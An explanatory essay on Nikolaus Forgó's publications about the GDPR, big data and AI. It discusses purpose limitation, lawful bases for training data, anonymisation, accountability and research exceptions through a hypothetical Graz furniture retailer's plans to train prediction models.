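# Nikolaus Forgó on the GDPR, Big Data and AI

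## Forgó's work and the steps of a data protection check

Nikolaus Forgó is professor of information technology and intellectual property law at the University of Vienna. Much of his writing is about European data protection law, the rules on what companies, public bodies and others may do with information about people. The central law in this field is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, in German DSGVO or DS-GVO), which has applied across the European Union since 25 May 2018.

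The GDPR has no separate rules for machine learning or for big data, the analysis of large, often combined data sets to find patterns that nobody specified in advance. The same rules apply as for a mailing list, and they are awkward to apply. A company must decide what it wants data for before it collects them, and may collect no more than it needs, whereas big data is attractive because it can reveal uses nobody had thought of, usually with as much data as possible.

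Forgó was born in Vienna in 1968 and studied law there and in Paris. He was professor of IT law and legal informatics at Leibniz University Hannover from 2000 to 2017, according to the University of Vienna's CV page, *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Nikolaus Forgó*. He was also the Hannover university's data protection officer, a job his books describe, from 2013 to 2017, and its chief information officer for the last two of those years. He moved to Vienna in October 2017 and heads the Department of Innovation and Digitalisation in Law. Since July 2018 he has been an expert member of Austria's Data Protection Council (Datenschutzrat), which advises the government and is separate from the authority that enforces the GDPR. He joined the Austrian AI Advisory Board in December 2023. A second University of Vienna profile, *Nikolaus Forgó*, also lists both memberships as current, but neither page is dated.

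Forgó's role on each book matters because an editor need not agree with his contributors. The University of Vienna's *Publications Univ.-Prof. Dr. Nikolaus Forgó* lists a short German commentary on the GDPR, published with the lawyer Lukas Feiler in 2016, and an English one, published with Feiler and M. Weigl in 2018. A commentary explains a law article by article. Forgó and Feiler's later German commentary, *EU-DSGVO und DSG* (2022), has 658 pages and also covers the Austrian data protection act, the DSG. Forgó's main text on big data is a 2017 chapter on purpose limitation, which he wrote with S. Hänold and B. Schütze for a volume he also co-edited. The same year, he was the sole author of the section on Article 21 GDPR, the right to object to processing, in a German online commentary.

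Forgó worked on two commentaries on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. He wrote *KI-VO* (656 pages) with Feiler, but only edited *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act: A Commentary*, with Ceyhun Necati Pehlivan and Peggy Valcke. The University of Vienna's *List of Publications of Team Forgó and Team Eisenberger* shows, for instance, that Thomas Sebastian Binder and Iris Eisenberger wrote the second commentary's pages on Article 59, which covers reusing personal data to develop AI systems in a supervised test environment, so the conclusions in those pages are theirs rather than Forgó's.

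### The handbook on corporate data protection

*Betrieblicher Datenschutz* ("corporate data protection"), which Forgó edited with the lawyers Marcus Helfrich and Jochen Schneider, is far larger than any of his commentaries with Feiler. It grew from 1,331 pages in the second edition (2017) to 1,639 in the third (2019), and no newer edition can be found. It seems to be meant for in-house lawyers and company data protection officers, since it covers agreements with works councils, outsourcing contracts, whistleblower hotlines, the sale of a company and trade in addresses.

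The book has fifteen parts. It begins with general law and the organisation of data protection inside a firm, then covers business functions from staff records to web shops and patient files. Security, disputes and penalties come near the end, followed by reports on seven other countries. Each of the first fourteen parts ends with an annex on Austrian law.

Forgó is named as an author, rather than an editor, of Part VIII, chapter 3, *Datenschutz in der Telekommunikation* (Forgó, Helfrich and colleagues, 2019), which covers telecommunications. The contents list doesn't name chapter authors, so it gives no basis for crediting him with any other chapter.

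No heading in the 2019 edition mentions artificial intelligence or machine learning. "Big data" appears twice, once in a chapter on archiving, beside data portability and avoiding duplicate records, and once as an item of about two pages under outsourcing. Profiling comes under direct marketing. Scoring gets much more space. The chapter on creditworthiness has headings on whether a score is itself personal data, whether a prediction relates to a person, and scoring under the GDPR. The chapter on online payment has a heading on the ban on automated decisions. A reader with a machine-learning project would do best to start with these two chapters.

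### The order of a check

An imaginary furniture retailer in Graz sells online in Austria and Germany. It holds the names, addresses, orders and payment dates of 80,000 customers, along with the notes that service staff type during calls. It collected this data to deliver furniture and send bills, and an outside IT firm runs the database. The retailer now wants to train a model on the records to work out from past orders which customers tend to pay late. The model would then score each new order, and the retailer would offer or refuse purchase on invoice without anyone looking at the case.

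Part I, chapter 5 of the handbook sets out how to examine such a plan. It starts with the relation between the GDPR and national law, which outsiders easily forget. An EU regulation applies directly, without a national act, but the GDPR has many opening clauses that let member states make their own rules. Feiler and Forgó list a dozen or so in *Eine Praxiseinführung in die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung*, their introduction to the commentary. These clauses cover matters such as the age at which a child can consent (14 in Austria), the conditions for reusing scientific data, and whether national law may allow automated decisions without consent. Feiler and Forgó repeat an old label for such laws, "limping regulation", because nobody can safely read the GDPR without also reading the national act.

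The GDPR contains no rule on which country's national act applies. Feiler and Forgó regard this as an oversight and would fill the gap by analogy, applying the act of the country whose supervisory authority has the lead over the company. For the Graz retailer this would mean Austrian law, even for its German customers. The proposal is sensible, but it is their own, and a court could reject it. The German act covers private companies that process personal data in Germany, so if a court rejected the analogy and the IT firm's servers stood in Munich, the retailer might have to comply with both acts.

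**Are the data personal?** The GDPR applies only to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person (the "data subject"). Feiler and Forgó judge identifiability objectively. On their reading, the means that third parties could lawfully use to identify someone count as well as the retailer's own. A retailer that replaces names with customer numbers but keeps the key therefore still holds personal data. The GDPR calls this replacement pseudonymisation. Anonymous data fall outside the regulation but are much harder to produce.

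The GDPR also doesn't cover records on customers who have died. It doesn't cover records on corporate customers either, unless the company's name contains a person's name, as with a carpentry business named after its owner. In Austria, however, section 1 of the DSG protects companies' data as well. Feiler and Forgó think this is unnecessary because trade secrets law already protects such data, but they note that the provision is still in force.

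Some of the retailer's data need more care than the rest. If a service note records that a customer could not take delivery because of chemotherapy, it contains health data. Health data are one of the special categories in Article 9 GDPR, along with genetic data, biometric data used for identification, and data on ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership and sex life. Such data can easily go unnoticed in free-text fields, and a team that copies the whole database into a training set copies them too.

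**Does an exception apply?** The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activity, such as private use of a social network. It also excludes national security, criminal justice and unstructured paper files. None of these exceptions covers a shop's electronic customer database. Moving abroad would not help the shop either, because a company without any base in the EU is still subject to the GDPR if it offers goods or services to people there, even free of charge, or monitors their behaviour. Feiler and Forgó's example of monitoring is an advertising network that logs people's browsing to show them personalised advertisements.

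The next concept, processing, covers any handling of personal data, from collection through sorting, analysis and storage to deletion. Copying the customer records to a new server, cleaning them and running the training all count as processing.

**Who is responsible?** The controller decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf without making those decisions. In Feiler and Forgó's example, which matches the Graz case, a company that outsources its customer database remains the controller, and the IT provider is its processor. The EDPB (2021), the board of European data protection authorities, considers these roles very important because they determine who answers for compliance and how people can exercise their rights.

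Feiler and Forgó observe that the GDPR made it less attractive to be a processor, which matters more now than when the regulation was new. Under the 1995 directive, processors had few duties but could not use the data for their own ends. The GDPR kept that restriction, gave processors duties of their own and exposed them to the same fines as controllers. Many firms that used to insist on being processors, they write, now try to become controllers. If the retailer's IT firm asks to use the furniture customers' records to improve its own prediction software, it is asking to pursue its own purpose. It would be a controller for that use and would need its own legal ground.

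**Which principles and which lawful basis?** Article 5 GDPR contains the principles that every controller must observe:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: processing needs a legal ground, and the people concerned must be able to understand what happens to their data.
- Purpose limitation: a company collects data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not reuse them in a way incompatible with those purposes. Use for a new purpose is further processing, and a compatibility test in Article 6(4) decides whether the new purpose is close enough to the old one.
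- Data minimisation: the data must be adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. Feiler and Forgó give the case of an employer who wants to know how much data each employee downloads, and who logs the name of every file and the time of every download as well. The size alone would have done.
- Accuracy: data must be correct and, where the purpose demands it, up to date.
- Storage limitation: once the purpose no longer requires the data, the company must delete or anonymise them. It may keep contract files to defend itself against claims, but not after every conceivable claim has expired.
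- Integrity and confidentiality: the company must keep the data secure. Feiler and Forgó find the name too narrow, since the principle also covers availability and protection against unlawful processing, and would prefer "security and lawfulness".

For the retailer, purpose limitation is the obvious obstacle, because customers gave their addresses to get a sofa delivered. Storage limitation is easier to overlook. A model that learns from payment behaviour improves with years of history, but the retailer may have kept some of the older records longer than it should.

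The retailer also needs a lawful basis. Feiler and Forgó describe the system as a general ban on processing personal data, with exceptions where a ground in the regulation permits it. Article 6 lists the grounds for ordinary data. They include consent, the performance of a contract, and legitimate interests, the last of which requires weighing the interests of the controller or a third party against those of the data subject. Articles 9 and 10 set stricter rules for special categories of data and data on criminal convictions.

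**What duties and rights follow?** The handbook divides the controller's duties into those owed to data subjects, above all the duty to inform them, and the internal management of data protection. It covers data subjects' rights last, including the right to object and the right to complain to a supervisory authority. Many of these rights correspond to a duty of the controller. Article 22 sets separate rules for decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The retailer's plan to refuse purchase on invoice based on a score at least comes close to such a decision.

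Feiler and Forgó's to-do list for controllers is shorter. A company should set up a basic compliance programme, with a data protection officer where the law requires one or it makes sense. It should also record its processing activities, check the legal basis of each, write proper privacy notices, and find a legal ground for any transfer of data abroad. They say these five steps do not guarantee full compliance but help a company spend limited money and staff on what matters most, a realistic aim given a maximum fine of 20 million euros or 4% of the group's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the Graz project, the record would need an entry for model training, with its purpose and the kinds of data involved. Where a high risk to people is likely, Article 35 GDPR also requires a written impact assessment before the processing starts.

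### Accountability: how much must a company be able to prove?

A retailer that has gone through all these steps correctly may still be unable to prove it. Accountability under Article 5(2) GDPR requires the controller both to comply with the principles and to be able to prove that it does. A practice guide by the German data protection association GDD (2022) adds a third element, regular review. In practice, the duty means keeping records. Hansen (2023) writes in *Risiko und Rechenschaftspflicht* that "Accountability calls for documentation". However, Mertens, in *Accountability im europäischen Datenschutzrecht*, finds it far from clear what exactly a controller must do.

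The handbook covers the problem in a separate chapter at the start of Part II, again with no author listed in the contents. Its headings show that the chapter first examines how far the duties of proof in Article 5(2), Article 24(1) and some scattered special provisions reach, using the usual legal methods of wording, drafting history, purpose and place in the system. It then raises doubts, based on the rule of law, about reading these duties too widely. One is proportionality, since a duty to document everything can impose a greater burden than the protection justifies. Another is legal certainty, because a company should be able to tell from the law what records it must keep. The chapter then discusses administrative proceedings, fines and criminal cases, claims by data subjects, and civil damages separately.

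That separation is useful because a missing document has different consequences in each setting. Suppose a customer complains about the Graz retailer's model, and the retailer cannot produce a written explanation of why it thought the training was lawful.

Reading Article 5(2) of the GDPR widely, as placing the burden of proof on the company, conflicts with the presumption of innocence when the authority is considering a fine. The company would have to prove its innocence to avoid paying. Feiler and Forgó therefore read Article 5(2) as a substantive duty to hold evidence of compliance, not as a rule on the burden of proof. In their view, the authority can enforce this duty but cannot fine a company for breaching it.

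The first half of this argument is persuasive for fines, but the second half is harder to reconcile with the text, since Article 83(5) GDPR provides for fines for breaches of the basic principles in Article 5 and makes no exception for Article 5(2). The practical difference may be small, because an authority can order the retailer to correct its documentation and fine it if it doesn't comply. The authority can also fine the retailer under Article 83(4) for failing to keep a record of processing activities.

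A customer who sues for damages is in a much better position, because the controller must prove that its security measures were appropriate. The EU's Court of Justice held this in December 2023, in a case about a cyberattack on the Bulgarian tax agency (C-340/21), and derived it from the principle of accountability. So in civil cases Article 5(2) does shift the burden of proof, at least on security. Feiler and Forgó's statement that it does not shift the burden is too broad if applied beyond fines.

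A gap in the documentation does not by itself make the processing unlawful, though. In May 2023 the Court held in a German case (C-60/22) that a person was not entitled to have data erased because an authority lacked a complete record of processing and an agreement on joint responsibility. Backer Heuveldop (2023), in *Rechenschaftspflicht in der DSGVO*, highlights the passage stating that breach of a single duty is not enough to show a breach of the fundamental right to data protection. The retailer's customer could not have records removed from the training set merely because the retailer forgot to list the training in its record of processing. This reasoning would not apply if the retailer had no lawful basis for the training.

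The handbook's solution is to scale the duties of proof to risk. One heading calls them *Vor-Vorfeldschutz*, roughly protection two steps ahead of any harm. The reasoning is presumably that data protection law already applies before anyone suffers damage and the duty to document compliance applies even earlier, so that duty should be lighter where the risk is low. The chapter takes its factors directly from Article 24(1): the nature, scope, circumstances and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risks. Article 5(2) has no such wording, so the argument depends on reading the two provisions together. GDD also reads them together, and holds that accountability always presupposes an assessment of proportionality and risk.

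This seems the better reading, but the company that rates the risk also saves itself work by rating it low. If a retailer calls its project harmless and writes nothing down, nobody can check the rating, so even small projects need some record of the risk assessment. A page might do if the Graz retailer only wanted to forecast how many sofas to order for spring. If it wanted a model to help decide who may pay later, it should expect, before training began, to write down a justification for the choice of data, the legal ground and the effects on the people it turns down.

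## Specifying a purpose and reusing data for big-data analysis

Whether the Graz retailer may train a model on its delivery and billing records depends first on purpose limitation. Forgó, Stefanie Hänold and Benjamin Schütze examine this principle in "The Principle of Purpose Limitation and Big Data", a chapter in *New Technology, Big Data and the Law* (2017), published some months before the GDPR began to apply.

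According to the chapter's abstract, collecting data for any possible big-data analytics isn't a specific enough purpose. A company that doesn't yet know what its data will be useful for therefore can't satisfy the principle by stating that purpose.

The chapter traces purpose limitation through the European Convention on Human Rights, two Council of Europe resolutions from 1973 and 1974, the Council's data protection convention and the OECD's privacy guidelines before reaching the EU's 1995 directive. The 1973 resolution, written with early electronic databanks in mind, already restricted using stored information for other purposes, which weakens the complaint that purpose limitation comes from a time when nobody foresaw the reuse of data.

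### How specific must a purpose be?

The chapter then discusses the words "specified, explicit and legitimate" in turn. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) sets out what European data protection authorities expect under each. A specified purpose is precise enough to be useful to customers and to let the company build safeguards around it. "Improving user experience" and "for commercial purposes" are generally too vague. In 2014 the Dutch authority rejected "the provision of the Google service" as too vague. An explicit purpose is one the company has expressed clearly, and a legitimate one also complies with all other law, such as employment and anti-discrimination law. A small shop can give less detail than a multinational, and scientists may describe their purposes more broadly.

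Funta and Kohlenz (2026) argue in *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning Under the GDPR*, which deals with the sales sector, that "machine learning" doesn't qualify as a purpose either. They reason that a company can't say in advance what an exploratory model will find or what that will mean for customers. This is convincing for open-ended data mining but goes too far for a model with a fixed task. Machine learning is a method, and a company can use it for a specific purpose. A customer can understand what will happen from a statement such as "We use past orders to forecast cancellations, so that we book the right number of delivery vans."

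Biega and Finck conclude from such examples that careful wording can make almost any lawful purpose pass, and that a company may be tempted to list purposes it doesn't yet pursue in case it needs them later. They regard the requirement to specify a purpose as largely an exercise in legal drafting. The ban on incompatible reuse is a much stronger limit. Better wording would help the Graz retailer with new customers, but not with the data it already holds.

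### The compatibility test

The 1995 directive also banned incompatible reuse but contained no criteria for judging it. Forgó, Hänold and Schütze have a heading on the inclusion of such a test in the text of the GDPR. The change was smaller than it looks, because, as Mayer-Schönberger and Padova (2016), in *Regime Change?*, point out, the authorities had already issued similar guidance. The difference is that companies can't treat Article 6(4) as mere advice. It requires them to consider, among other things:

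- any link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context in which the company collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, in particular whether they include special categories or criminal convictions
- the possible consequences of the reuse for those people
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation

The leading case is *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (*Digi*), which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided in 2022. After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to find and correct the errors, then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker accessed data on around 322,000 people and told the company. The Hungarian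 data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forint, about 248,000 euros.

The CJEU held that copying the data into a new database was already further processing. A company must assess compatibility only if the new purpose differs from the original one. The reuse must then have a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" to the original purposes and stay within customers' legitimate expectations. Fixing errors in a subscriber database met this standard on the facts before the Court, since such errors can disrupt the service that subscribers pay for. Keeping the copy after the tests breached storage limitation, and it was irrelevant that Digi had forgotten to delete it.

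In its final decision, the court in Budapest annulled the finding on purpose limitation, and the authority cut the fine to 80 million forint for the storage and security failings, as the lawyer Bálint Halász reports (Halász, in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*). The court also remarked that meeting even one of the Article 6(4) factors may be enough. A company would be unwise to rely on this, because the CJEU told national courts to consider the factors together with all the circumstances of the case.

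A simpler model than the one for late payment might use the Graz retailer's billing records to predict which orders customers will cancel before delivery. The retailer would use the predictions only to decide how many vans to book. This purpose is closely linked to the original one, since the retailer collected the data to fulfil orders, and few customers would be surprised that a furniture shop plans its deliveries. The training data isn't sensitive if it covers order dates, prices and past cancellations but leaves out the service notes, which include remarks about illness. The predictions don't affect how any customer is treated. If the retailer also replaces names with numbers, restricts access and deletes the training copy afterwards, the reuse is probably compatible with the original purpose.

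The retailer might instead use the same predictions to demand a 30% deposit from customers who seem likely to cancel. The records, model and safeguards are the same, but someone who gave an address to have a sofa delivered must now pay in advance because of a forecast, which they had no reason to expect. The link to the original purpose is also weaker, because the retailer is now protecting itself against particular customers. This use would probably fail the compatibility test, though a court might be more lenient about a small deposit. The late-payment model, which the retailer would use to refuse purchase on invoice altogether, is closer to the deposit example than to the van example.

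If the new purpose is incompatible, the retailer can't justify the reuse by choosing another lawful basis from Article 6, although Article 6(4) allows exceptions for consent and for certain EU or national laws. The retailer could also anonymise the data, if it is able to. Even if the purpose is compatible, Article 13(3) GDPR requires the retailer to tell customers about it before the reuse begins.

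Funta and Kohlenz argue that if the retailer later trains an advertising model on the van-planning data, it must compare advertising with the original purposes of delivery and billing, not with van planning. The wording of Article 6(4) supports them. If a company could compare each new purpose only with the one before, it could reach almost any purpose through a series of small, compatible steps.

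### Does compatible reuse need a fresh lawful basis?

Suppose the van-planning model passes the test. Forgó, Hänold and Schütze have a heading on the "waiver" of the legal-basis requirement for compatible use, so they evidently thought the GDPR contained one. The waiver comes from recital 50, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. Under it, compatible reuse requires no legal basis "separate from that which allowed the collection". Mayer-Schönberger and Padova read the recital the same way, and the same reading appears in the guidelines of PANELFIT, an EU-funded research project.

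The legal commentary *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* disagrees, arguing that a legal basis is mandatory and that the recital is misleadingly worded. Funta and Kohlenz agree that reuse needs its own basis. They point out that Article 8(2) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires both specified purposes and a legitimate basis, so meeting one requirement can't replace meeting the other. The drafting history also supports their view. Mayer-Schönberger and Padova report that a Council draft of June 2015 would have made processing for statistics and research lawful in its own right, but that the final text left this out.

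*Digi* doesn't quite settle the dispute. The CJEU stated that any processing must satisfy one of the conditions in Article 6, but nobody had asked it whether the original condition could also cover the reuse. In practice the answer often makes little difference. The retailer collected its data to perform contracts, and that basis covers only processing necessary to perform them, which training a model rarely is. Even on a literal reading of recital 50, the original basis would be hard to stretch that far, so the retailer should look for a separate one before it starts.

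### Research and statistics

A company can skip the compatibility test for some purposes. Under Article 5(1)(b) GDPR, reuse for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics does not count as incompatible, provided the company applies the safeguards in Article 89. A heading in the chapter describes this as a "new privileging rule", although the 1995 directive already contained a similar one. Mayer-Schönberger and Padova considered the exception for statistics the most promising route for big data in Europe, because most big-data analysis is statistical and private companies can use the exception.

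The exception is narrow, however. Recital 162 requires that the results be aggregate data and that nobody use them to support measures or decisions about a particular person. Mayer-Schönberger and Padova give an example for the old directive that is close to the Graz case. A company may forecast what share of its customers will leave, but the exception doesn't let it predict which ones will leave and offer them special deals. The retailer could therefore forecast the weekly number of cancelled orders as a statistic, but the deposit scheme would not qualify.

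Training a model falls in between. Biega and Finck suggest that training on many people's data might count as statistics even if applying the model to one person doesn't. They admit that the two steps can't always be separated, since some recommendation methods produce the individual results during training. They also infer that such training would be exempt from data minimisation. That inference is wrong, because Article 89(1) expressly names minimisation among the aims of the safeguards.

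The suggestion is doubtful where a company trains the model to score individuals. Funta and Kohlenz reject the privilege for most sales applications because the value of these applications lies in acting on individual profiles. Theirs is the better view, because otherwise a company could split any scoring project in two and exempt the first half. They accept that some consumer research could qualify as scientific research, but only under strong safeguards and without commercial exploitation. Excluding commercial exploitation is stricter than recital 159, which includes applied and privately funded research.

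National law also matters, because the GDPR lets member states set conditions for statistical use. Mayer-Schönberger and Padova therefore expected some two dozen different regimes. In Austria, section 7 of the DSG suits the weekly forecast because it allows a controller to use data it lawfully collected for other purposes for research or statistics, as long as it isn't seeking results about individuals.

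The EU may soon define the research privilege more precisely. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, notes that no EU law defines research in its operative provisions. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a definition for the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Research could also serve a commercial interest under the draft. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

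In November 2026, before negotiations between the EU institutions, the research association Science Europe asked in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* for the definition of research to depend on the nature and methods of the work, not on its expected contribution to innovation. The distinction matters outside universities because almost any company can describe product development as innovation, but far fewer could show that they follow scientific methods.

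### Reuse in AI sandboxes

Article 59 of the AI Act also allows developers to train and test certain AI systems on personal data lawfully collected for other purposes, if they do so in a regulatory sandbox, a test environment supervised by an authority. The system must serve a substantial public interest in a listed field, such as public health, environmental protection, energy, transport safety or public administration. The developer must need the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised or synthetic data must be inadequate for this.

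The developer must also keep the data in a separate, protected environment, must not let the processing lead to decisions affecting the people concerned, and must delete the data when its participation ends. A hospital group training a system to detect a disease might qualify. The furniture retailer would not qualify, because avoiding cancelled sofa orders is not a substantial public interest.

### Should the principle be abandoned?

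Some authors, including Mayer-Schönberger and Padova, think these exceptions are too small a remedy. They argue that much of the value of data appears only when it is reused and an analyst finds something nobody was looking for. They cite the language app Duolingo, whose engineers noticed that Spanish speakers learning English progressed steadily until a particular lesson and then got confused. Moving that lesson later would significantly improve their success. The engineers had no such hypothesis when they set up the data collection.

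Because people click consent buttons without reading, the two authors propose relying less on consent and more on rules about permitted and prohibited uses, like those for food, medicines and cars. Companies would have to assess the risks of a use beforehand and take responsibility for it. Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins went further in 2016, writing in a passage that Biega and Finck quote that purpose limitation "will have to be abandoned".

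Duolingo is a weak example for this argument. Learners gave their answers to learn a language, and using those answers to improve the course would very likely pass the compatibility test. The harder cases, which people also have most reason to object to, arise when a company uses data from one part of life in another, as when an insurer buys shopping records.

Forgó, Hänold and Schütze appear to stand between these positions. In one heading they call the GDPR "a hybrid of old and new", nearly the same words Mayer-Schönberger and Padova had used a year earlier. Their headings cover both the old requirements that continue and the new openings for reuse. In the abstract they call for data protection principles to be further analysed and refined, a more modest aim than abolishing them. They close with the GDPR's consequences for big-data applications, but the abstract and headings don't show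 how much room they thought it left.

Biega and Finck answer the critics with technical evidence that many systems could work with much less data. They cite a 2008 study by Andreas Krause and Eric Horvitz, who found that each additional piece of information about users improved personalised search less than the one before. Others have found similar diminishing returns in translation, image and speech recognition, and recommendations. In simulations, recommendation systems also worked well on recent data alone. Biega and colleagues found that personalisation could remain good even when they shuffled search queries and product ratings between users' profiles. Biega and Finck also cite Google's move to delete new users' web activity by default after 3 or 18 months as a sign that companies can operate under such limits.

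This evidence is useful but limited. The paper gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a company would lose by dropping half its data. Additional data also still improves accuracy, even if by smaller amounts, and a company may well find the last percentage point worth paying for. Biega and Finck warn that even where average accuracy hardly falls, using less data can make a system worse for some people or groups, and that removing sensitive attributes makes it harder to check whether the system treats groups fairly.

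Their idea for automating the compatibility test is less convincing. They imagine an outdoor shop that collected ratings to recommend hiking gear and now wants to recommend hiking clothes. They suggest one could argue that the purposes are compatible if data that improve the first kind of recommendation also improve the second. This reasoning works for the shop, but usefulness is a poor guide in general. A customer's furniture orders might help a retailer predict a divorce, but that wouldn't justify using them for this purpose.

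The two camps disagree less about reuse than their language suggests, because the compatibility test already weighs a use's effects on people, which Mayer-Schönberger and Padova want the law to regulate. Trained models are a problem for both camps. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) warn of a few models being reused for ever wider purposes, and if a model contains no personal data, the GDPR doesn't restrict passing it on for new purposes.

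The real disagreement is about collection. Mayer-Schönberger and Padova describe big data as opportunistic, with companies gathering whatever they can before they have a use for it, and they concede that the GDPR still restricts this. If the Graz retailer recorded how long each logged-in customer looked at each sofa, just in case the data later proved useful, it would break the law even before training a model.

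## Finding a lawful basis for training data and limiting what is used

Even if its new purpose is compatible with the old one, the Graz retailer needs a lawful basis for training, unless it can anonymise the records by cutting every link to its customers. In *An ethico-legal framework for social data science*, Forgó, Hänold and colleagues (2020) warn against relying on anonymisation. The ten authors come from law, philosophy and computer science, and wrote the paper for SoBigData, an EU-funded platform where researchers find and analyse data on how people travel, phone and post online.

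### Why anonymisation is unreliable

According to the paper, large data sets have become harder to anonymise, and the anonymisation may not last. A method of re-identifying people that is too expensive today may be affordable in a few years, so researchers have to keep checking that the data is still anonymous. One of the paper's examples is taxi fare records, which look harmless but can be combined with other information to work out which passengers visited strip clubs.

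The paper uses phone records from Pisa to show how to measure the risk. A program called Sociometer sorts phone users into residents, commuters and visitors. It doesn't need the full call records, so the researchers first condense them into profiles. Each profile records how often a person was in the area in each time slot, separately for weekdays and weekends, and leaves out the exact day and time of every call.

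A second program, PRUDEnce, then tests whether an attacker could still identify someone in the data. It assumes the attacker knows the time of every call the target made in the town over one, two, three or four weeks. The attacker rebuilds as much of the target's profile as possible and looks for matches. The risk is one divided by the number of matching profiles. In the paper's illustration, Eve knows two weeks of Alice's calls and finds one match, so the risk is 100%. If she knows only one week, two profiles match and the risk is 50%. PRUDEnce repeats this for everyone in the data, and the researchers alter only the risky profiles.

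This is a sensible way to keep useful detail, but the percentages come from a hypothetical attack on one person. The paper doesn't report how many people in Pisa were at high risk, or how well Sociometer worked after the changes. The measure also leaves out some harm. If both matching profiles show a weekend visit to Pisa, Eve learns that Alice was there without knowing which profile is hers.

The law on pseudonymised data has changed since the paper appeared. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided by the CJEU in September 2025, an EU banking authority had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that such data remain personal for the body that has the key but may not be personal for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. The case concerned the data protection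 rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

Feiler and Forgó's objective reading, under which other people's lawful means of identification always count, is hard to maintain after this judgment. If the Graz retailer sends coded records to an outside research group and keeps the key, the group may hold no personal data. The retailer still holds personal data and needs a lawful basis for sending the records.

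### Responsibility and paperwork on a research platform

SoBigData treats whoever provides a data set as its controller. A researcher who downloads personal data also becomes a controller from that moment. If someone withdraws consent, the provider must normally erase the data and tell everyone who received it.

The authors regard the platform's operator as only an intermediary, not a controller of the research data. This is the weakest part of their scheme. An operator that hosts other people's data and lets users analyse it is usually at least a processor. In December 2025 the CJEU also held in *Russmedia* that an online marketplace was a controller of the personal data in its users' advertisements. A research platform differs from a marketplace, but its operator could no longer count on being treated as a mere intermediary.

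Forgó and colleagues accept that researchers often lack consent from the people in their data. They name two possible grounds: legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f), or the research exception for special categories of data in Article 9(2)(j), together with national law. However, the CJEU held in December 2023 that processing health data requires both a basis in Article 6 and an exception in Article 9. Public universities may also have to rely on the performance of a public task instead of legitimate interests, which public authorities can't use as a basis when carrying out their tasks.

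Researchers on the platform work through these questions by filling in an assessment form. They must briefly explain why they think they meet each requirement, since ticking boxes makes it easy to decide too soon. The form comes with a guide that gives examples. Filling in the form doesn't replace the impact assessment under Article 35. People without legal training may still find the form difficult, but it was not simplified further because researchers might then break the law by accident.

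Where researchers can't contact people individually, they publish an information document that covers, among other things, the source of the data, the legal basis, the privacy risks, the storage period and the public benefit of the research. The authors consider this important because outsiders can hold researchers to account only if they know what the researchers are doing. However, few people will search a research platform for data about themselves, so the document is a limited substitute for a letter.

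SoBigData already had an ethics board, but its senior members had no time to examine every project. The platform therefore added an "operational" board of more accessible researchers from ethics, law and computing. They review proposals and articles, help with the form and improve the training materials. A company could copy this arrangement cheaply. The Graz retailer, for example, might ask its data protection officer, an engineer and someone from customer service to look at each model before training.

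### Using less data

Data minimisation applies even when a project has a lawful basis. SoBigData's guidance on location data gives the example of someone studying traffic, who needs to know how many cars use a road but not where a particular driver is. The researcher can therefore make the locations less precise, as long as the traffic pattern remains visible. Precise GPS traces can also show regular visits to a place of worship, which suggest a person's religion.

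The retailer can apply the same idea to its van-planning model. To forecast cancellations by district, it needs the postcode and delivery week, but not the street address or the exact time of the order. Where it is unclear whether the model needs a field, the retailer could train one version with it and one without. If customers' ages barely improve the forecast, the retailer will struggle to argue that it needs them.

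The ethical part of the paper suggests that a noble purpose can justify collecting far more data than an ignoble one. That is reasonable as ethics but risky as legal advice. A better purpose may need more data, and it weighs more heavily when a controller balances interests, but it doesn't permit the controller to collect data it doesn't need for that purpose.

### Consent in health research

Forgó was sceptical about consent well before the GDPR applied. *My Health Data* (Forgó, 2014), a set of slides from October 2014, lists among the lessons of his research projects that informed consent is not a universal solution, and adds "Anonymisation neither". People routinely agree to terms they haven't read. One slide quotes an online game shop's terms, which gave the shop an option on the immortal soul of every customer who ordered on 1 April 2010.

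The slides compare three drafts of the GDPR. The Commission's draft would have allowed research without consent if anonymous data were not enough and the researchers pseudonymised the data properly and stored the key separately. The draft by Jan Philipp Albrecht, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the file, let member states waive consent only for research of "exceptionally high public interests". Parliament's version lowered this to a high public interest, but still required that the research could not possibly be done any other way. Forgó objected that 28 member states would each have to decide what that meant. He published a journal article with the same title as the slides, *My health data—your research* (2015), a few months later.

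The final GDPR dropped Parliament's strict consent rule but left much of the decision to national law. *Health Research, Consent and the GDPR Exemption* (2019) concludes that in practice member states decide how to balance protecting health data with enabling research. Forgó's worry about 28 different answers was therefore largely justified. According to Poche in *Compliance Considerations for GDPR Consent in Biotech Clinical Research*, national differences over consent still complicate companies' plans for reusing trial data.

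Eight years after the slides, Forgó helped design a way to make consent work better. *Active Informed Consent to Boost the Application of Machine Learning in Medicine* (Gerardi, Barud and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote with seven others, starts from the problem that patients usually give their data to one study, so other researchers can't combine the data into the large sets that machine learning needs.

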